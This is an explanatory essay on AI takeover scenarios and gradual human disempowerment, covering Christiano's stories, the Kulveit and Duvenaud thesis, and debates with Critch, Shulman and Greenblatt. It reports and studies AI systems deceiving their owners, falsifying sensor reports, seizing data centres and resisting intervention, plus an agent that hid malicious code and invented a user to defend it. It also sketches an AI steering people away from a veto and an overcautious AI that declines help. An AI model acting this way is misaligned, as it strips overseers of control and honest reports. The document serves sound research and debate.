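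The systems now aim at a world in which no one ever reports a problem. While people understand what is going on, such a world is nearly the same as one without problems. But as machines take over building the sensors and communication lines, problems can increasingly exist without being reported. For a time, people also have AI watchdogs trained to explain what is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, nobody can tell a true warning from a false one. Some auditors always report that all is well, while those trained to be more sceptical always report a danger they cannot demonstrate in terms people understand.

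Finally, the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while every measure indicates that nothing has gone wrong.

A reader asked why no inspection system would expose the plan and collect the reward for doing so. Christiano replied that people would have to be unable to recognise the plan as bad even after someone had pointed out every catch. He admitted that this was one of the main ways the story was gloomier than he expected. He also thought events might unfold more slowly than the roughly three years he had in mind, giving people and their AI assistants time to solve the problem. But he thought the story was too cheerful in another respect, because AI fraud and theft would likely overwhelm a less competent society much sooner.

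Christiano expected some people at MIRI to find this particular failure very implausible. The systems could instead learn to want high scores for themselves, or acquire some unrelated goal and behave well only until they had enough power. More cameras would do much less to restrain such systems, which he thought would usually turn on people earlier.

### Whether these systems are aligned

Christiano counts every machine in the 2021 story as misaligned. The financial adviser can predict that its client will be furious about the Ponzi scheme, and it invests in it anyway. The systems that maintain the sensors build in weaknesses that no owner wants. An aligned watchdog would explain to people, as well as it could, how the sensors might fail and recommend policies to prevent it. The story has no machine that tries to help people but fails because of what the other machines do.

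The 2019 essay belongs in the same category because it describes what happens if intent alignment fails. The city's police system counts as aligned only if alignment means pursuing the target that officials set. Officials set that target because they wanted less crime, so if alignment means pursuing what they wanted, the system fails as soon as it recommends the confusing form. So unless the first, looser definition is right, Christiano's stories don't support the claim that aligned systems are enough to cause a catastrophe.

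One of his examples is harder to classify as aligned or misaligned. He expects companies that pursue profit to end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. If a company's owners want the profit and do not care how they get it, an AI system that manipulates customers is aligned with the owners but harmful to everyone else, much like the advisers of the two firms that dropped human review. But later in Christiano's story, the investors' own advisers deceive them about what their money achieves, and those advisers are misaligned on any strict test.

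The story otherwise closely resembles Critch's Production Web. In both accounts, many systems share power, people grow richer as they lose their understanding of the economy, and any country that stops alone suffers heavily. The accounts differ in what would prevent the disaster. If a single company ran the whole economy, Critch's competitive pressure would disappear, but the company would still have to train its systems on things it could measure. The frauds and falsified reports in Christiano's story would disappear if every system honestly tried to help its owner, but Critch would still worry about owners whom competition keeps from slowing down. Solving either problem would make the 2021 story much less likely, because aligned watchdogs would explain the danger, and countries that trusted each other could halt while experts investigated.

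### Christiano's view in November 2026

In December 2021 Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no more stop them than a private citizen can stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover or soon after.

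Christiano's 2021 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures lost value over the whole future and the second is a probability for three years on the fastest path, but he is clearly far more alarmed now. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he put the risk of takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

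His near-term worry has also moved away from the setting of his earlier stories. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says his first reason for alarm is that AI research could be automated, because better AI systems could then do more and better research on their successors. He thought full automation could easily take from several months to several years. The 2019 essay assumed that AI would spread widely before anything went badly wrong, but allowed that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory. He now argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond human control. Such a future leaves little room for decades of misleading crime figures, although he places much of the risk further out than the next year.

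His statements about training have changed much less. In September he warned, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), that reinforcement learning could lead AI agents to undermine human control and hide their tracks in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward. He added that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. At the lectures he described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. Field recounts that the agent hid the evidence from the person who maintained the software and invented another user to argue that the code was acceptable. The agent deceived people to finish an assigned task, which fits the worry about measurable goals well, but this is weaker evidence for Part II because nothing in the account suggests that the agent wanted influence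 for any other purpose.

Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down later. Competition is the obstacle. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported his warning of a "race to the bottom among AI developers". He singled out the case where the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. In his 2021 story, people could still have shut the factories down at one stage, but they kept them running because they could not get China to stop as well.

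## Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose influence over economy, culture and state

*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over what people now do. It could in principle happen while every machine does what its owner asks, unlike in Christiano's stories, where the machines deceive their owners. Six researchers set out the idea in January 2025, and a version appeared that year at the machine learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). One of the six, David Krueger, had developed the multiplicity thesis with Critch in 2020.

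Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions need people to pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that it will disappear once machines can do nearly all of the same things better or more cheaply. Institutions could then grow whether or not people did well. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot among AI systems. As in Critch's Production Web, those who refuse to replace humans lose ground to those who replace them.

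### The economy

Most people influence the economy by working and by spending what they earn. Economists often answer fears about automation with *comparative advantage*: even if machines do everything better, more gets produced when they do the work where their lead is greatest and people do the rest. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, accepted the principle in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thinks it would fail in practice because employing a person costs more than the wage. Suppose a clerk's work is worth $3 an hour to a highly automated firm, but waiting for the clerk and correcting mistakes costs $4. The firm would lose money even if the clerk worked for free.

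Duvenaud expects employers to see adults much as they now see 12-year-olds, whom nobody wants to hire even for a dollar an hour. A hospital would look reckless if it let a human surgeon operate when a machine was safer, so even managers who were very fond of people could stop employing them.

Losing wages would matter less if people owned the machines and received the profits. Duvenaud considers this protection fragile. English aristocrats owned the land and knew many of the entrepreneurs before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth it created went to others. At the time of the interview, ordinary savers could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI because both were private. A public listing removes that barrier, but people far from the centre of the machine economy might still earn lower returns, and the difference would compound.

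Suppose ordinary households own 90% of all wealth and earn 3% a year on it, while a few better-placed owners have the other 10% and earn 10% a year. If everyone reinvests everything, households are more than four times richer after 50 years, but their share of total wealth has fallen to 25%, and after a century it is about 1%.

For a long time, people might not mind losing influence. Duvenaud expects most goods and services to become much cheaper, and he thinks the dangerous phase will come later, when land or energy becomes scarce again. In the example, total wealth grows almost sixteenfold in 50 years. If land prices rise as fast, households will be four times richer but able to buy only about 28% as much land as at the start. Families that already own land could keep it, unless they have to pay a tax on its rising value. Duvenaud imagines the rest of society coming to regard a family on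 its own acre as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds.

Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that space contains far more resources than Earth, so leaving people part of the planet would mean giving up very little. Duvenaud agreed that a single world authority could make and keep such a promise. He thought that without one, people would be like monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. The city's residents as a whole might prefer to protect the jungle, but whoever lives at the jungle's edge has a reason to take the next piece. He admitted he had no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small rent forever.

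### Culture

In this argument, culture means everything people learn from each other, including norms, stories, art and beliefs. Duvenaud credits Kulveit with this part of the thesis. Groups whose customs left them hungry, defenceless or childless tended to disappear or to adopt the customs of more successful neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex, though a crusade and the Inquisition did much to end it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is otherwise sceptical but praises the underlying point. Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but an economy that runs without human labour would remove that requirement.

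AI also changes who makes culture and how it spreads. People already pick up ideas from talking to AI systems, and Duvenaud expects AI agents to develop ideas and norms among themselves, with little human involvement.

He uses clickbait to explain why people might not stop a change they dislike. Many viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are producing. But a maker who switches to long educational videos loses viewers to those who keep making clickbait. Giving each maker a faithful AI adviser would not change that incentive, just as it did not for the two firms that dropped human review.

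Attachment to AI could create another obstacle. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire its older model GPT-4o, but so many users had formed close relationships with GPT-4o that the company reversed the decision. Duvenaud saw this as an early sign that people will campaign for AI systems to receive resources, and perhaps rights, though he did not count it as disempowerment because users got what they wanted.

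Tom Davidson, a researcher, argued in a response to the thesis that people who still have money will keep paying for culture they like, even if machines make it. On his view, people would lose most of their cultural influence only after losing much of their economic power. Duvenaud replied that this market might survive but would be tiny beside the culture machines produce for each other. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss would start with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms radicalised politics and weakened trust in institutions within about a decade. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were, so this evidence doesn't settle which loss would come first.

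### The state

Duvenaud thinks voters have always had fairly weak control over governments, and that Western governments have treated people well for two or three centuries mainly because they needed their citizens. He repeats Allan Dafoe's explanation that eighteenth-century Prussia began educating ordinary people because armies with muskets needed capable soldiers. The elite disliked this but had to compete with other countries. Duvenaud argues that if military competition helped give people power, it could also take that power away.

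AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, any of whom may refuse. With a robot army, control might depend on who has the administrator's password. Strikes and blockades would also be less effective. In 2022, Canadian truck drivers opposed to a vaccine requirement occupied the centre of Ottawa for weeks, which people without trucks or jobs could not easily do.

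Duvenaud predicts that politicians would promise to protect human jobs but find that slowing automation put their country at a disadvantage. Millions of people without work might depend on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They would have plenty of time to campaign for a larger share, possibly at other groups' expense. He expects governments to restrict protest to keep control.

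Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force this on a government. Formal models also give conflicting results. At a 2025 conference that Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant presented a game-theory model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and both keep spending heavily on welfare.

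The closest present-day comparison is with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by taxes on AI would, like oil states, lose their reason to look after citizens. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Duvenaud describes Saudi Arabia as a country where the well connected get comfortable jobs but have little political freedom, and contrasts it with Norway, where a strong democracy shared out the oil money. Norway shows that resource income does not have to weaken citizens' position. But Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army while the oil money came in, so their example is less reassuring for a country where machines do all of that.

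### How one loss leads to another

A government might raise 100 billion a year, 60 from taxes on wages and 40 from taxes on companies. If AI then replaces most workers, taxes on wages might bring in 10 and a few highly automated companies might pay the other 90. A general strike would threaten a tenth of the government's income, down from more than half. A single company that pays 30 would have more leverage than the strikers, because it could threaten to move abroad.

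When such a company asks for looser rules on automation and political advertising, ministers have a strong reason to agree. The company uses the looser automation rules to replace more staff, and the looser advertising rules to persuade voters, many of whom get their news through its AI services, that automation is good for them. Fewer people then organise against automation, tax revenue from wages falls again, and ministers have even less reason to resist the next request.

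Normally voters can make governments tax companies, and journalists can expose both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks weaken together, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) compares this kind of spiral to a city that gradually falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, so each crime makes the next one harder to punish. Unlike the gang's takeover, gradual disempowerment could result from ordinary lobbying and cost-cutting, without anyone meaning to weaken society's defences.

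Governments may also overlook the slow decline of human work while they rush to help industries that visibly collapse, as in the scenario of *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). In that scenario, elections continue, and representatives approve what automated systems recommend.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume uninterrupted AI progress. The chain of events above is open to the same objection because it leaves out the possibility that angry voters could remove the ministers in an election. Wages would still supply much of the state's revenue for several years, so voters would have both a grievance and the power to act on it. The thesis is most plausible if voters don't notice their losses during those years, or if other countries punish any country that acts.

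One way to act early would be a *token tax*, a charge on the small units of text that AI models process. Its supporters want governments to adopt it before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax could replace lost revenue from taxes on wages, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI. To protect citizens' bargaining power, the law would probably also have to give citizens a right to the money.

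### What alignment would leave unsolved

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They think the loss of influence could be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

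Even if every system served its principal, people could fail to coordinate, as the two firms did. Duvenaud compares this to world wars, which people can see coming and still fail to prevent.

A system can also serve its principal at other people's expense, for instance by helping a ministry suppress protests. Duvenaud expects governments to keep fully obedient systems for themselves and allow the public only restricted versions, which would refuse to organise an effective protest. He says the thesis is mainly about whether institutions keep serving people and only secondarily about conflict between humans and AI.

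He calls aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope, and he does not know whether better coordination or stronger competition would win. In an online discussion of the thesis, one of its co-authors conceded that aligning systems with their designers' intentions might be enough. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and argues that the most convincing versions of the thesis either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. The imaginary government and its largest taxpayers fit the second description. For the world to end up under no human's control, the ministers and owners must lose their influence too, perhaps in the way British monarchs became figureheads. This step is one of the least developed in the argument.

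### Definitions, models and measures

Later work has tried to make the thesis more precise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic way to restore it. It describes effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A low score alone does not show permanent disempowerment, since people might recover. The scale does not measure how influence is divided, so a society run by a small group of people might score well.

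*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person with an AI adviser. At each step the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

chance of an outcome = (1 − ε) × its chance without advice + ε × its chance if the person follows the advice

The value of ε rises as the person uses the adviser and falls with disuse, so an adviser that seeks influence can use what it has now to gain more later. If useful tips on small matters raise ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the adviser directs half of the person's decisions instead of a tenth. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. It probably overstates their loss of control, and it covers only one person's choices, not a whole society's.

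*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar result to Kulveit and colleagues without assuming any competition. Suppose an AI system correctly aims to improve human welfare and expects its plan to add 100 units of welfare. A 5% chance that people will veto the plan lowers the expected gain by 5 units. If the system can steer people away from the veto by giving up 1 unit, it gains 4 units overall by doing so, unless its goal also values a working veto. People would keep their formal authority, but it would no longer change anything. Under a strict test, this system is not aligned with a principal who wants the veto to work. But the argument suggests that ending competition between companies or countries would not by itself keep people in control.

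Measuring the loss is difficult too. In 2025 Kulveit, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, and others were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions for forecasters. Duvenaud warned that one possible measure, the share of national income that goes to humans, could stay high while ordinary people became poor if AI-human hybrids won the legal status of humans. Useful help is also hard to distinguish from lost control, since a politician who relies on AI may be better informed or may just be passing on its decisions.

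*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a narrower problem, *situational disempowerment*, in real conversations with AI. Roughly, this happens when a conversation distorts a person's beliefs or leads to judgements and actions that aren't really their own. It can happen without any lasting change in society, but it could contribute to such a change if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, even though the teams' work reflected human values less well.

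### Duvenaud's estimate and the interests of AI

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%. He used "doom" to mean a world in which almost everything he values has been lost, whether or not people are still alive. The figure covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. He thought the most likely future was a mixture of the two, in which people slowly lose control of the state until a coup or a misaligned AI quickly takes whatever control they have left.

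Most of the estimate also depends on what he values. If he counted a thriving, competitive world of non-human minds as a good outcome, he would lower the estimate to 5 or 10%. That remainder is roughly the chance he gives to a stable world power that locks in bad values. He thought competition would probably prevent any such power from lasting, but he said nobody should take his view on this very seriously.

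Some critics think a non-human future could be good, and they draw the opposite lesson from the English aristocracy. The aristocrats lost power as industry grew, but many still lived well and most other people gained. The critics argue that if AI systems have interests that count morally, a society in which those systems flourish might be worth having even if humans no longer run it. Property law could protect people, as it now protects pensioners who couldn't defend their savings by force. Wiblin added that humans who keep control might use AI systems indefinitely without caring about their welfare.

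Duvenaud agrees that people have strong incentives to ignore any suffering in machines. But he expects competition to favour whatever grows fastest, and those beings may not be happy or kind and might exploit AI systems of their own. If people stay in control, they can still decide, after thinking about it, to hand most of the future to AI. If they lose control first, he thinks a good result would be a lucky coincidence.

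Another argument for letting go is that people a thousand years ago would have made a terrible mistake by fixing their values forever, so people today should not fix theirs either. Duvenaud calls this a moral optical illusion. The past looks worse the further its values are from today's, and a future that drifted away from today's values would look worse by the same measure. Wiblin replied that this assumes there are no objective moral facts for later generations to discover. Duvenaud answered that even if such facts exist, nothing in competition would make AI systems care about them.

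His reply works best against people who would let competition decide. It is weaker against a negotiated settlement that gave both humans and AI systems secure rights, and it offers AI systems little protection while humans are still making up their minds.

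## The objection that aligned AI systems would warn people and prevent the outcome

An AI system that really served its owner would presumably warn the owner of an approaching disaster. Several researchers made this objection to Critch's Production Web, where competition among automated companies ends in human extinction, and others later made it to gradual disempowerment. Most of them are not high pessimists. Christiano, who pressed Critch hardest, was much less alarmed in 2021 than he is now, and a commenter who took a similar position in 2025 put the chance of doom at 5 to 20%. The objectors argue that the stories about competition become much harder to believe if someone knows how to build aligned systems, without claiming that anyone does.

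### What an aligned chief executive would do

Christiano asked why a company in Critch's story would maximise production if the AI systems running it served shareholders who want to receive the profits and stay alive. A company with such loyal AI systems would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, so it might look like the others in the story from outside. But its owners would still decide how to use the proceeds. If farmland ran short, a steel company's AI chief executive could buy farmland instead of a new furnace. Christiano pointed out that the machines in the story keep themselves supplied with factories and electricity while people run out of food and oxygen. He expected aligned machines to put as much effort into supplying the food and oxygen.

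Christiano also asked why the AI chief executive would not explain the danger to its board. Even if every company was trapped in the same race, he argued, each would gain from human help in escaping it. He also wanted to know what the system decides as its company stops benefiting people, and he could think of two possibilities. The system might have handed over to a misaligned successor, in which case misalignment caused the disaster. Or it might invest almost everything, because a company that spent money on people would fall behind. In that case, he asked why it could not gather resources as fast as its rivals and still let the shareholders decide how to use them.

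Critch replied that the board would already have given up its regular check-ins with the system in order to stay competitive, and that competition law may make it harder for boards to agree with each other to keep them.

Christiano called such a system misaligned and compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back without daily supervision. His answer is strong because the board doesn't need a say in every decision. Directors who no longer approve contracts could still ask the system once a year whether the company is on course to kill its owners, and an honest answer would fit on a page. A system that lies or stays silent is misaligned. If it tells the truth but the directors can't get other companies to slow down, they have a coordination problem, which somebody more powerful than a board may have to solve.

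One commenter suspected that Christiano and Critch were imagining different kinds of check-ins. If a small team can complete a check-in in a couple of days, a system that needs check-ins is only slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits much better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

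Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. In either case, an AI system built to raise the share price would do what the company asked and still harm the shareholders.

Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano was about the word "aligned". Critch would have called the companies' systems imperfectly aligned but was happy to say "misaligned" if Christiano preferred it. Christiano agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining. After they settled the terms, they still disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people.

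### How fast competition would squeeze out human values

To quantify that loss, Christiano supposed that the average saver in the world saves 99% and that a more human-minded one saves 95%, leaving more to spend on people. He estimated that the human-minded saver's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The exact figure depends on what the percentages apply to. If they are percentages of income, and everyone earns the same return, then wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate:

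human-minded saver's growth = 10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900-fold

That saver keeps about 69% of the original share. If the percentages apply to total wealth each time it doubles, the average saver's wealth grows 1.98-fold at each step and the human-minded saver's grows 1.90-fold. The economy needs about 13.5 steps to grow 10,000-fold, by which point the human-minded saver keeps about 57% of the original share, close to Christiano's figure. On either reading, a group that began with a tenth of the world's wealth would end with 6 or 7% of a much richer world.

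Competition favours people who care only about growth, but in this example it works very slowly. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more money than this from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might gradually win out, but he thought that would take even longer, and that war redistributes property much faster than either process. He expected any catastrophe caused by competition to come through war or insecure property, so he wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange.

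The calculation is less comforting if people keep saving at the world's current rate, which Christiano put at about 25%. On the first reading, someone saving 25% would become about ten times richer while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and would keep only 0.1% of their original share. The calculation also assumes that everyone earns the same return, but Duvenaud worried that ordinary savers would earn less than people close to the centre of the machine economy. An aligned AI adviser could make up for a client's lack of skill, but it might not be able to get the client into the best investments or defend the client's property.

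Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. But he thought ignoring them would bring a larger advantage early on, when business subcultures that care only about power could grow inside human societies and take them over. He drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups whose members share the same values coordinate better than mixed groups. Production is a simpler goal to bargain over than a society's values, which are complicated and hard to express, so the parts of two rival societies that maximise production might reach agreements more easily than the societies themselves could. Each part would be doing what its own society had asked, which was to work faster and keep up.

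Christiano asked for a concrete case and considered one in which the United States and China both make widgets. An American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would lose ground to one that charged for them, and charging would also benefit the United States. He saw no reason why the two widget industries would cooperate more closely than the two countries. Critch answered that two highly automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Such an agreement is plausible, but it would be an ordinary profitable deal and doesn't explain why the profits would stop reaching the owners.

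### A few governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman addressed the problem of a board that knows the truth but cannot make its rivals slow down. An agreement between the two firms that dropped human review would have worked if somebody could check on both firms and collect a penalty. Shulman thought a handful of governments could do that for the whole world.

He pointed out that economic power is concentrated. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. They had an even larger share of AI and computing. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

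Now suppose each government has a superintelligent adviser that is at least honest enough not to hide an approaching extermination. It tells the leaders that an unregulated race will probably kill them and everyone else. At home, it helps them detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow the state. Abroad, the leaders have only a few other governments to bargain with. Their governments are rich enough to give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Shulman expected leaders to act as they had over nuclear war, where their own lives were at stake, rather than as they had over climate change, where much of the benefit of acting goes to other people.

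He allowed for one important exception, which was that AI might let tiny firms and countries match the great powers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the great powers could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* also concludes that the number of actors matters, and that people could probably survive several superintelligences if only a few governments controlled them. A treaty among four governments is already hard to reach, so one that had to include four thousand companies might be impossible.

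Shulman claimed that reasonably effective alignment would remove well over half of the risk. He did not think honest advice made the world safe, because the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Another participant added that the slow stories only happen if governments repeatedly miss chances to shut the machines down. This participant knew of no exact precedent for such a long failure, but thought the response to Covid-19 and the lead-up to the Second World War came fairly close.

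A different participant replied with a new version of Critch's flash war, in which automated threats of retaliation set off a war that kills everyone. In this version, nobody knowingly gambles, and the systems mostly try to serve their governments. Leaders hand military decisions to AI because they wrongly believe it is extremely good at making them. The systems recommend threats that take effect almost instantly, and sincerely assure the leaders that this is the safest strategy. Then something triggers the threats. The leaders don't intervene, either because the war moves too fast or because they decide their AI still has a better chance than they do. The systems bargain badly, neither side is sure how determined the other is, and the war continues until humanity dies out or civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

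Shulman found it implausible that governments would irreversibly give so much power to such incompetent systems. An AI good enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should also be reasonably good at forecasting the risk, so leaders would hear in advance that war was likely. The other participant was less sure, because leaders might see a system do well in many fields and wrongly assume that it was equally good at war. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take control back, they might be afraid to do it in the middle of a battle.

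Shulman's reply assumes that AI systems will become good at predicting wars at the same time as they become good at fighting them. If that is right, the counter-story fails at its first step, but otherwise even a perfectly loyal adviser could give disastrous advice.

### Whether researchers should work on alignment or cooperation

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought Critch's story required both that humanity fail to coordinate and that AI systems fail to do what people want. He thought the story would be implausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe. He thought the same of Christiano's 2021 story about AI systems that keep every sensor reporting good news. Critch agreed.

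Critch and Christiano still had to decide which failure deserved more attention. Critch wanted more researchers to study bargaining and shared control, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. He said he would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying to do this. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's story the companies were trying to do this and failing.

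They also disagreed about what better alignment research would achieve. Critch thought companies release a product once it is reliable enough for their purposes, so progress on reliability mostly brings the release date forward. For example, if a company will release any system that scores at least 90 out of 100 for reliability, a breakthrough that gets it to 90 a year early leads it to release an equally good system a year early. A critic suggested that companies consider several qualities together. If the company instead wants reliability and speed to add up to 150, it might have planned to release a system with 90 for reliability and 60 for speed. A breakthrough that adds 10 points of reliability would let it release a more reliable system earlier, with 100 for reliability and 50 for speed. Critch acknowledged the distinction but thought reliability was so dominant in practice that his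 simpler picture was roughly right. Christiano noted that this fits poorly with Critch's story, in which companies accept less reliable alignment in return for more capable AI.

Shulman and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that people needed to solve cooperation between AI systems in advance, since capable aligned systems could do much of that research themselves. Shulman thought the more important bargains were those between people while they were still developing AI. Christiano similarly preferred to improve the institutions that already help people cooperate. Critch objected to releasing systems that fit badly into society in the hope that they would redesign themselves. He argued that giving everybody a more powerful loyal assistant could intensify existing conflicts. He wanted AI systems whose workings outsiders could inspect and whose effects they could recognise as beneficial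 and fair, because people fight less when they think an arrangement is fair.

Shah guessed that alignment work was somewhat more valuable for technical researchers to do, but he thought the difference was small compared with which subject a particular researcher found more interesting. Critch welcomed this. He complained that when he called alignment less valuable at the margin, people heard him telling alignment researchers to stop. Christiano replied that Critch had come close to saying that.

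### The same argument about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reopened the debate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought gradual disempowerment would not be an existential threat if each system really served a particular person. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their power. Before changing how an organisation is run, they could ask an AI adviser where the change would lead, and they would reject it if the adviser said they would end up powerless. This version of the argument needs less cooperation than Shulman's, because each leader only has to protect their own position. Greenblatt accepted that some people might use AI to deceive others and seize power, but he did not believe that leaders would wait until their own organisations had deceived them to ask for advice.

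Kulveit thought this overestimated how much power leaders have even today. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister mostly serves the institution in return for status and money. He also saw no sign that anyone was seriously trying to align AI with individual people. He imagined asking a polite, law-abiding AI how to avoid disempowerment. The AI would reply that the government needs massive reform, explain that it cannot help to destabilise the government, and offer mental health advice instead.

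Greenblatt's argument also appears in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which raises the question of how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if they had truthful superintelligent assistants. These leaders are few and deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish another for breaking an agreement. At worst, they could sit out the competition in a bunker and afterwards take control of whatever their AI delegates had won. The post's guess is that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

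In reply, Kulveit pointed to Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king now has almost no say in how it is spent. AI systems might likewise earn money in the name of people who no longer control it. A commenter objected that the British history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than a quiet drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. On this reading, an honest adviser would have seen many dangers to warn the king about.

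People might still lack an honest AI adviser. After arguing against the thesis, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* presents the strongest case it can in favor. In this scenario, companies find that customers prefer an AI that flatters them and their political side. The companies stop selling truthful systems, which make them and their products look bad, and governments choose systems that justify what they were already doing. The companies then deceive themselves about this, so their own staff lack truthful AI too. A minority keeps asking for the truth, but other people take its warnings as attacks, and the minority owns less than 1% of the world's wealth.

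The post describes this as coherent but not very likely, because AI has to be truthful about anything customers can check, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want a truthful system for themselves. The scenario again raises the question of what counts as "aligned", because an AI that tells people what they like to hear will satisfy them at first but fail them later. Christiano would presumably call such an AI misaligned, as he did the chief executive.

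### Two teams and a month's delay

Another participant, who defended the thesis, illustrated the argument from competition with a simple example. Two teams of people and AI compete for a week, and only the stronger one survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks its AI for the same, provided that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that Team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in charge.

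Greenblatt changed the model by giving B a random lead of between minus three and plus three months, so that neither team was certain to win. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and let the humans decide how to use it eventually. Keeping the humans alive takes almost no resources, and B's chance of winning stays close to 50%.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to pay for it. Greenblatt supposed that B spends one month on safety and then has a 50% chance of success. It now needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in two of the six possible months:

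chance that B wins with its humans in charge = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of the original chance, but B bears the burden only once. Greenblatt thought his opponent was assuming a burden that never ends. The difference is large in this model, because if B needed a month's delay for each new generation of AI, even the largest possible lead would be gone after three generations. His opponent did expect the burden to recur, since even a perfectly aligned system would need expensive checks before anyone could responsibly trust it, and teams willing to skip them would gain an advantage each time.

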